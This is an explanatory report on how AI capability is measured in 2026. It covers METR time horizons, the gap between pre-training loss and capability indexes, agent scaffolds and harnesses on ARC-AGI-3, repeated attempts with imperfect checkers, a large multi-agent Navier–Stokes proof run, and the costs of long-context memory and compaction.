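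Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier time-horizon plot. METR's larger update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and reports that measurement is becoming harder as the models improve. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

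*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tests how much the horizons depend on METR's assumptions. METR defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it. Including the people who failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical experts, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

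Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend on METR's chart can therefore stay straight even when the rate at which models are improving changes.

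METR also has a summary score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Like ECI, it lets models use as many output tokens as are useful, and this affects how both scores compare with loss.

### Different scores at the same loss

The best evidence that loss does not measure a large part of capability comes from models with almost the same loss. Kaplan published AECI scores alongside both companies' losses, and 机器之心 reports the figures.

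| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. At Epoch AI's later rate, a gain of that size takes about a year and a half. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text, but it scored 12 points lower. Most of the gain that Anthropic's models made at constant loss came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model that could reason at length before answering.

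Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a solution are easy. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and only one of them, which commits the model to a method, is hard to get right. If training raises the probability of the right choice from 1% to 50%, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding half the time, but its average loss on that solution falls by only ln 50 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.004. Getting slightly better at predicting variable names in code could lower its loss just as much. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss but could be extremely capable.

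*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but the two models also differ in inference compute. GPT-4o answers more or less at once, while o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. RL taught o3 to use those tokens well, so neither RL nor the extra tokens would have produced the whole gain alone. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

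They also cannot show how much a better base model adds to RL, because OpenAI did not release a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If those gains add up, a GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning would have scored 159. If a better base model also makes RL more effective, as Shen and colleagues found in chess, it would have scored higher still. The table is therefore good evidence that RL can raise capability without a better base model, but it does not show that pre-training had stopped being useful.

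Some of Anthropic's recent models also rank differently on loss and capability. Its internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4). The difference is small, and the internal model may not have been fully fine-tuned. Kaplan uses the older comparisons to argue against a safety limit based only on loss, because such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. He adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how quickly parameter updates shrink near the end of training.

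### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated the rate of this kind of progress from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after its training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts ECI from that loss and the release date.

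The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. For two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% figure (interval 35% to 75%).

Release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over time, including RL methods, training environments and the length of the models' reasoning, so the estimate does not isolate RL's share of progress. It also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because every model in the sample was a reasoning model. At OpenAI, nearly all the measured progress from GPT-4o to o3 came at a fixed loss, so a sample starting in 2024 might have attributed a much higher share of progress to release date.

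Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the figure applies to the leading closed models. Developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed models, which might let them improve their fine-tuning faster than a company at the frontier can, but closed developers have more money for RL. If companies agreed to cap loss, they would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. If the figure did apply and nothing else changed, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

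Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice among them hardly affected the estimate. It is therefore less of a concern that OpenAI's chart measures loss only on code, although none of the 19 models came from OpenAI's recent series.

### How stable is the link between compute and scores?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what benchmark score a developer can expect after fine-tuning a model pre-trained with a given amount of compute. They used results for about 5,000 open-weight models, mostly from a public leaderboard, and tested about 2,000 more themselves. Typical scores varied too much to be useful, because people fine-tune the same base model in many ways, often badly. The researchers therefore estimated a boundary,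 the score that only 2% of models with the same pre-training compute beat.

The team modelled the boundary as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. To test whether it changed over time, they divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. The earlier curve still fit newer models on four of six benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and general knowledge. Newer models kept scoring above the curve on difficult mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following.

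The two kinds of benchmark also differed in how much fine-tuning helped. Base models were already fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. Between the start and end of Zhang and colleagues' data, the best score they would expect from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. (Models of the same size can use different amounts of compute, because developers can train a small model on more text.) Fine-tuning has made small models very good at mathematics, but knowledge still depends heavily on having a large base model.

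More compute did not reliably improve a base model's raw scores. In about 30% of comparisons between neighboring amounts of compute, the larger amount went with a lower score, compared with only about 5% for the boundary after fine-tuning. This suggests that compute gives a model potential that the developer then has to bring out, which would also explain why a new base model can seem disappointing at first.

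These results support the second premise of the stronger claim, that pre-training and RL produce real capability, at least as far as benchmarks can test it. But they cover only public models up to the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, and the modest training compute of most 2026 Claude models suggests this has happened at the frontier. The boundary is a better guide for developers who use well-known methods than for those who invent new methods.

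### Why loss bent and the indexes did not

If lower loss makes models more capable, OpenAI's capability scores should have risen faster once its loss began to fall steeply in February 2026. Techkoll reports that METR expected something similar, but found no break in the trend of either ECI or MCI at that time.

OpenAI's AECI scores did not rise faster when its loss fell faster. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the score rose by about 24 points a year, faster than before, with almost no change in loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) also dates the acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores to 2024. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose by only about 17 points a year.

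A simple conversion from loss to capability cannot account for both periods. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the further fall of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would add 41 points, for a score of 178, close to the actual 176.4. But GPT-6.2 Astra uses long reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not. The conversion attributes the whole gain between them to lower loss and none to RL and reasoning, which had already brought o3 large gains.

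In a research note on December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. They think models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Pre-training loss measures only the first. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can run its network 10,000 times, building on earlier steps and correcting mistakes, so its final answer depends on how good each step is and how well the steps work together. ECI and MCI measure both, because they allow models to use output tokens flexibly.

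The indexes could then keep rising at a steady rate even if the source of the gains changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of tokens added 13 points a year in 2024 and 2025 and better prediction added 3. If those contributions swapped in 2026, the index would still rise by 16 points a year, and the change would be visible only in the loss curve.

Research at OpenAI supports one half of this account. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. 机器之心, reporting Kaplan's discussion of OpenAI's findings, also says that models do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. We would expect this if lower loss lets a model do more with each token.

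The other half has less support. For the indexes to have stayed on trend, gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. That is plausible, because the S-curves for RL suggest that teaching a model to reason brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. But nobody has published a separate measure of how well OpenAI's models use their tokens, and without one, this second factor could be used to explain almost any mismatch between loss and the indexes. METR says its research notes are unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

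Running every OpenAI model since GPT-4o on the same benchmarks, with a fixed and fairly small limit on output tokens, would test METR's hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, scores should rise slowly until early 2026 and then quickly, like the improvement in loss. If they don't start rising faster, the extra improvement in loss may have been too specific to OpenAI's code to matter elsewhere, or the benchmarks may not measure the abilities it brought.

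If the hypothesis holds, further progress on the indexes depends more on pre-training than it did in 2024 and 2025, so a slowdown in pre-training would slow that progress more than it did then. The indexes would also not measure a practical benefit of lower loss. A model that gets more done with each token can reach the same ECI with shorter answers, which makes it faster and may make it cheaper to run.

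## What agent scaffolds and more inference compute add

A model's score on ECI or on METR's tasks also depends on its scaffold and on how many tokens it can use. A company pays for a better model mainly during training, and for extra tokens every time someone uses the system. A better scaffold is comparatively cheap to write, but the next model may make it unnecessary.

### The agent loop

Most scaffolds run a simple loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model reasons about what to do and writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of time or tokens. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a scaffold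 called ReAct that does little more than run this loop.

Developers can extend the loop with test and retry, in which the scaffold tests each attempt and returns any failures to the model, as Codex CLI did when GPT-5.2 ported the HTML parser. A scaffold can also compare several possible actions before taking one. METR's Triframe scaffold runs many copies of the model before every action. One copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and another group compares the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one.

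In delegation, a main agent gives parts of the job to other agents that work at the same time. Latent Space, an AI newsletter with early access to GPT-6 Astra, often had one Astra agent managing 20 to 50 others. A single agent produced about 33 tokens a second, which at $50 per million tokens costs about $6 an hour, so fifty would cost about $300 an hour.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score is higher when the player completes more of a game and uses fewer actions relative to people playing for the first time. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean a model finished 62.7% of the games.

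The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on semi-private games from its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, using both its own standard harness and one with OpenAI's settings. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the foundation's results, with the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's harness |
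|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at almost every move. OpenAI's harness keeps the private reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long (compaction).

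This also explains how the better score could cost less. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in OpenAI's harness than in the other one, counting only the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both.

ARC Prize treats the scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models from all companies under the same minimal conditions, and each model must write down what it will need later. OpenAI's harness measures how well Astra does with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the 37-point gap probably comes more from Astra losing access to reasoning it had learned to rely on than from any intelligence in OpenAI's harness. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts provider-specific settings as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims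 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

To see what a better model adds, we have to keep the harness fixed. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's score in the standard harness as 62.7%. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Better models therefore raised scores more than the better harness did.

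Raising reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in OpenAI's, where the score was already near its maximum. Max effort was also the cheapest setting in the standard harness, presumably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves.

### Repeated attempts and checkers

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognizes a correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

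probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% in ten attempts and 95% in 29. A system that usually fails can therefore be quite dependable if each attempt takes little compute and the checker is good at recognizing successes.

In practice, repeated attempts help less than this because tasks differ in difficulty. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four. The result is about what we would expect if 31% of the tasks were out of reach and Sol had an 81% chance on each of the others. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt, more than Sol solved within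 four, and 99.2% within four.

Without a way to check answers, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct answer, but a user who picks one at random still has only a 30% chance of getting a correct one. Voting helps only if no single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

An agent that retries until a checker accepts its answer can end up with a wrong one if the checker is imperfect. If the checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and each attempt is correct with probability p, then the accepted answer is correct with probability p / (p + 0.02(1 − p)).

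| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts, perfect checker | 100 attempts, perfect checker | Accepted answer is correct, 2% checker error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a checker that mistakenly accepts 2% of wrong answers will accept about 20 bad answers for every good one. More attempts do not improve that ratio, so harder problems need much stricter checkers.

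Agents often check their own work poorly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined thousands of agent runs and found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, describe an agent that had to collect a participant's documents. It missed a valid declaration and sent an unnecessary reminder. Its check afterwards found nothing wrong because it covered only the files the agent had downloaded.

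When a program can score the results, several attempts with a cheaper model can beat one with an expensive model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times each on 36 long tasks, such as making code for AI chips run faster. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 out of 1 at an estimated $89.90 per run. GPT-5.5's best result from three runs averaged 0.772, at $16.50 per run or $49.50 for all three. Taking the best of three runs helped the weakest models most and roughly halved the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

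### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel on the Millennium Prize problem of whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 88 hours, the agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In the run described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents used an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other. Nobody knew which answer was right, so some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to prove that it can break down.

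OpenAI's staff also steered the effort. A group of nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

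These agents could start from the best results so far, whereas independent agents would have repeated much of each other's early work, so the formula for independent attempts does not describe this run. Even so, the agents worked alone most of the time. They produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work.

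The final proof did have a reliable checker. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the proof passed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the approach relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools on closely related problems, and has suggested that the company benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was released. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its tools helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

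OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

The run shows that a very large group of agents can make progress together on a single problem, but how much the group's size contributed is unknown because OpenAI reports no attempt by 100 or 1,000 agents with the same model and hints. The friction-free problem took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, but it was a different problem that OpenAI had expected to be easier.

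### Paying at every use

Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the recent gains from RL came from longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had trained the later model from the earlier one. Claude 3.7 scored 34 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Its lead was only 6 points when both models used the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. By the same method, longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92% on competition mathematics.

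If he is right, much of the progress is expensive to use. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for a longer answer each time it gives one. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord adds that steady gains each time inference compute is multiplied are not strong evidence of better reasoning, because repeated guessing with a checker can produce a similar curve. He thinks OpenAI's o1 probably did better than repeated guessing would, but the company's chart could not show by how much.

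Ord extends the argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR's chart shows that agents can do longer and longer tasks, but not what each task costs. If task length and cost both triple in a year, an agent costs the same per hour of human work as before. If cost grows faster than task length, agents become less competitive with people even as their time horizons rise. Ord found moderate evidence that cost was growing faster.

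In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending a larger share of what a person would charge for the same job. A longer job usually takes an agent more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $2 and an eight-hour job for $16, while a person charges $100 an hour. The agent's bill has risen eightfold but is still 2% of the human cost, so the extra spending doesn't count as inference scaling.

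By that standard, METR's data do not support Ord's concern. A separate analysis of them found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% time horizon had not risen from one leading model to the next. With AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

Several newer results also show models reaching a given level of ability with less money or time. According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matches Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding-agent tasks at less than half the cost per task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

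The fall is not universal. Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same score on its broader Intelligence Index, but TNW reports that Astra cost 75% more per task at maximum effort.

Ord's calculation is convincing for one of the first reasoning models, which was allowed to think far longer than its predecessor. But it describes 2026 poorly, because better models have often needed less time or fewer tokens for the same work. Extra tokens also don't always help. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its estimated time horizon barely changed.

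### Whether scaffold gains last

Many AI researchers think clever scaffolds soon become unnecessary. Developers find a trick that helps today's model, such as asking it to plan first, and the next model learns to do this in training. For example, developers first prompted models to reason at length, then trained them to do so with RL.

Some evidence supports this view. METR compared its simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with the much more elaborate commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code performed almost exactly as well as ReAct when both used Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did no better than Triframe when both used GPT-5. But the agents worked alone in this test, and companies design the commercial scaffolds mostly for use with a person who checks in. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an experiment that ran the same model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code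 scaffold. The model solved between 23% and 39% of 50 programming tasks, with no statistically significant improvement over time.

In August 2026, the chip company NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 had completed all 183 levels of ARC-AGI-3's public games using NVIDIA's AVO scaffold, which adds lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The same model had scored about 30% in ARC Prize's standard harness, although NVIDIA warns that the two tests differed in too many ways to measure AVO's contribution. A month later, Astra nearly matched the AVO result on the semi-private games without a supervisor, using only retained reasoning and compaction.

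If models were learning to do everything a scaffold can do, the choice of scaffold should matter less with each new generation of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench that fit this prediction, but newer comparisons often do not.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 15.6 points |
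| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | SWE-bench | 4.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, Level 2 | 28 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness-Bench, general tasks | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4 | 11.1 points |

The GAIA result comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models, but the results contradicted this. The 28-point figure probably overstates the effect for ordinary use. It excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those count as failures. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other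 two.

In Harness-Bench, by contrast, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds and found that models with higher average scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold. Nine of the ten had gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points, while a small Qwen model had a gap of 39.2. But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the ten.

Li, Zhou and colleagues give the best explanation of why the gaps persist. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, which model scored higher depended on whether the scaffold was OpenHands or PI. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of tasks in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI.

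In a sample of 192 failures during runs, the models began almost all the repairs without a prompt from the scaffold. It often mattered whether the scaffold returned the failure in a usable form. The scaffold PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs waited for a final command that never finished, and the model received no sign that anything was wrong. The model Astra usually set its own time limits, which helps explain why it did well with PI. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, which ended 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

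These results suggest that the absorption view is right about strategies but wrong about scaffolds as a whole. A model can learn to plan, set time limits and repair mistakes, but it cannot learn to overcome a scaffold that hides an error, erases its reasoning or stops it before it can recover. Scaffold design will still matter for better models, but mostly by removing these obstacles, and removing each one gives a one-time gain.

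Better scaffolds are therefore unlikely to keep raising capability for long without better models. A stronger model also doesn't necessarily perform best in the most elaborate scaffold, or in the one its own developer sells. Astra got its highest Terminal-Bench score in PI, a lean scaffold, at $4.66 per task. It scored 5 points lower in OpenAI's Codex and 8 points lower in DeepSeek's scaffold, where each task cost $19.94.

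## Memory over long tasks

GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept discarding its reasoning, and the games in that benchmark are short compared with a research project. Over weeks of work, an agent loses information even in a well-designed scaffold. Researchers disagree about whether better notes can fix this or whether models need to keep learning as they work.

### Weights, context and files

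A system built on a language model can keep information in its weights, in its context window or in outside files. The weights, or parameters, hold what the model learned in training, such as how Python works, and they normally stay the same while people use it. The context window is the text the model can consider at once, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its earlier reasoning. Outside files can hold far more, but the model has to read a file into its context to use it.

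Suppose an agent spends three weeks making a company's training software faster. In the first week, it finds that one test machine gives unreliable timings, and an engineer asks it to leave a certain file alone. The weights contain neither fact, because training ended before the project began. Both facts enter the context window, but they won't stay there long. At about 33 tokens a second, the speed Latent Space saw from a single GPT-6 Astra agent, the agent's own output would fill a million-token window in about eight and a half hours. Three weeks of nonstop work would produce about 60 million tokens. The agent can save both facts in a file, but in the third week it has to realize it should look for them and then find them among its other notes.

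### What a long context costs

Even if a window could hold the whole project, it would be expensive to use. Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, each layer computes a key, which helps the network judge whether that token matters to a later one, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. Keys and values come in several sets, called heads, so that the network can look for different kinds of connection at once. The chips keep all of them in memory, because the model would otherwise have to compute them again for each new token. The memory this takes is

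bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 covers the key and the value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. A million tokens take some 330 GB. That is more than four times the memory of an 80 GB NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, for one conversation, at a time when memory chips are scarce. The 60 million tokens of the three-week project would take about 20 terabytes.

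Long contexts also slow a model down, because it has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for three open-weight models on H100s, an output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

Developers have several ways to reduce these costs:

- **Sharing heads.** The example already includes this. If the network had 64 attention heads and each had its own keys and values, a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes. Letting groups of eight heads share one set cuts that to 330 GB.
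- **Compressing.** The model can store a shorter code for each token and rebuild the keys and values from it. With 512 numbers per layer instead of 2,048, the example would need 82 GB. Using one byte per number instead of two would halve any of these figures.
- **Sparse attention.** For each new token, the network picks out a limited number of earlier tokens and ignores the rest. This saves time, but the chips may still have to store everything, because a later token might need any of it.
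- **Mixed architectures.** Most layers see only recent text or carry a running summary of fixed size, and a few attend to everything. Step 3.7 Flash, for instance, has three layers that see only the last 512 tokens for each layer with full attention. In the example, that pattern would also bring a million tokens down to about 82 GB.

As long as some layers attend to the whole text, the cost still grows with its length. Qwen 3 Coder Next, the model whose costs rose sevenfold, has a mixed architecture. A network that kept only fixed-size summaries would avoid this growth but would have to discard more as the text got longer.

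### Finding items and reasoning over them

The best models can now find information in a very long context almost perfectly. In one of OpenAI's tests, eight similar requests and their answers, such as eight poems on the same subject, are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce a particular answer.

| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
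| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Finding the right poem is easier than reasoning over a whole project, because the question describes what to look for and the model can ignore everything else once it has found the poem. An agent checking whether its new plan conflicts with anything it learned in the past three weeks has no such description to search with, and it has to keep looking after it finds one relevant passage.

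Combining two facts from a long text is harder than finding one. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given a million characters of text, answered correctly 94% of the time when it needed one piece of evidence and 81% when it needed two. If it had found each piece independently 94% of the time, it would have scored 88%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 100% to 93%.

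In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) made the search itself harder. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters (roughly 128,000 tokens) and asked them to find five in a row that were in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. It succeeded 23% of the time when asked for the longest alphabetical run, because it had to keep track of the best run so far and rule out all the others. When they scattered eight near-misses through the list, each with one pair of strings swapped, its score dropped to 1%, but it went back up to 98% when they put the near-misses next to the right answer.

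Models usually failed because they used up their 16,000 output tokens. When the limit was 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. An agent with a command line could also solve all of these puzzles with a short program. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can do by reading alone than of what a whole system can do.

A program helps less when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical deductions of increasing depth, with longer inputs for the deeper ones. The inputs were well within the advertised context windows, but most models got much worse beyond a depth of 10, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until 16. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0, or 66.7 when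 it reasoned step by step. All these models are older than Astra, which may do better. But near-perfect retrieval does not show that a model understands everything in its context window.

### Compaction and notes

Most scaffolds rely on compaction, which replaces the history with the model's own summary of it. Many compact well before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) attributes this to "context rot", in which accuracy falls as the context grows, even though the relevant information is all still there.

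In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can continue a task from a summary of its earlier work. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then condensed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

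The losses depended on where the agent had stored its progress. For the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with only the half-finished code, without a summary or history.

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

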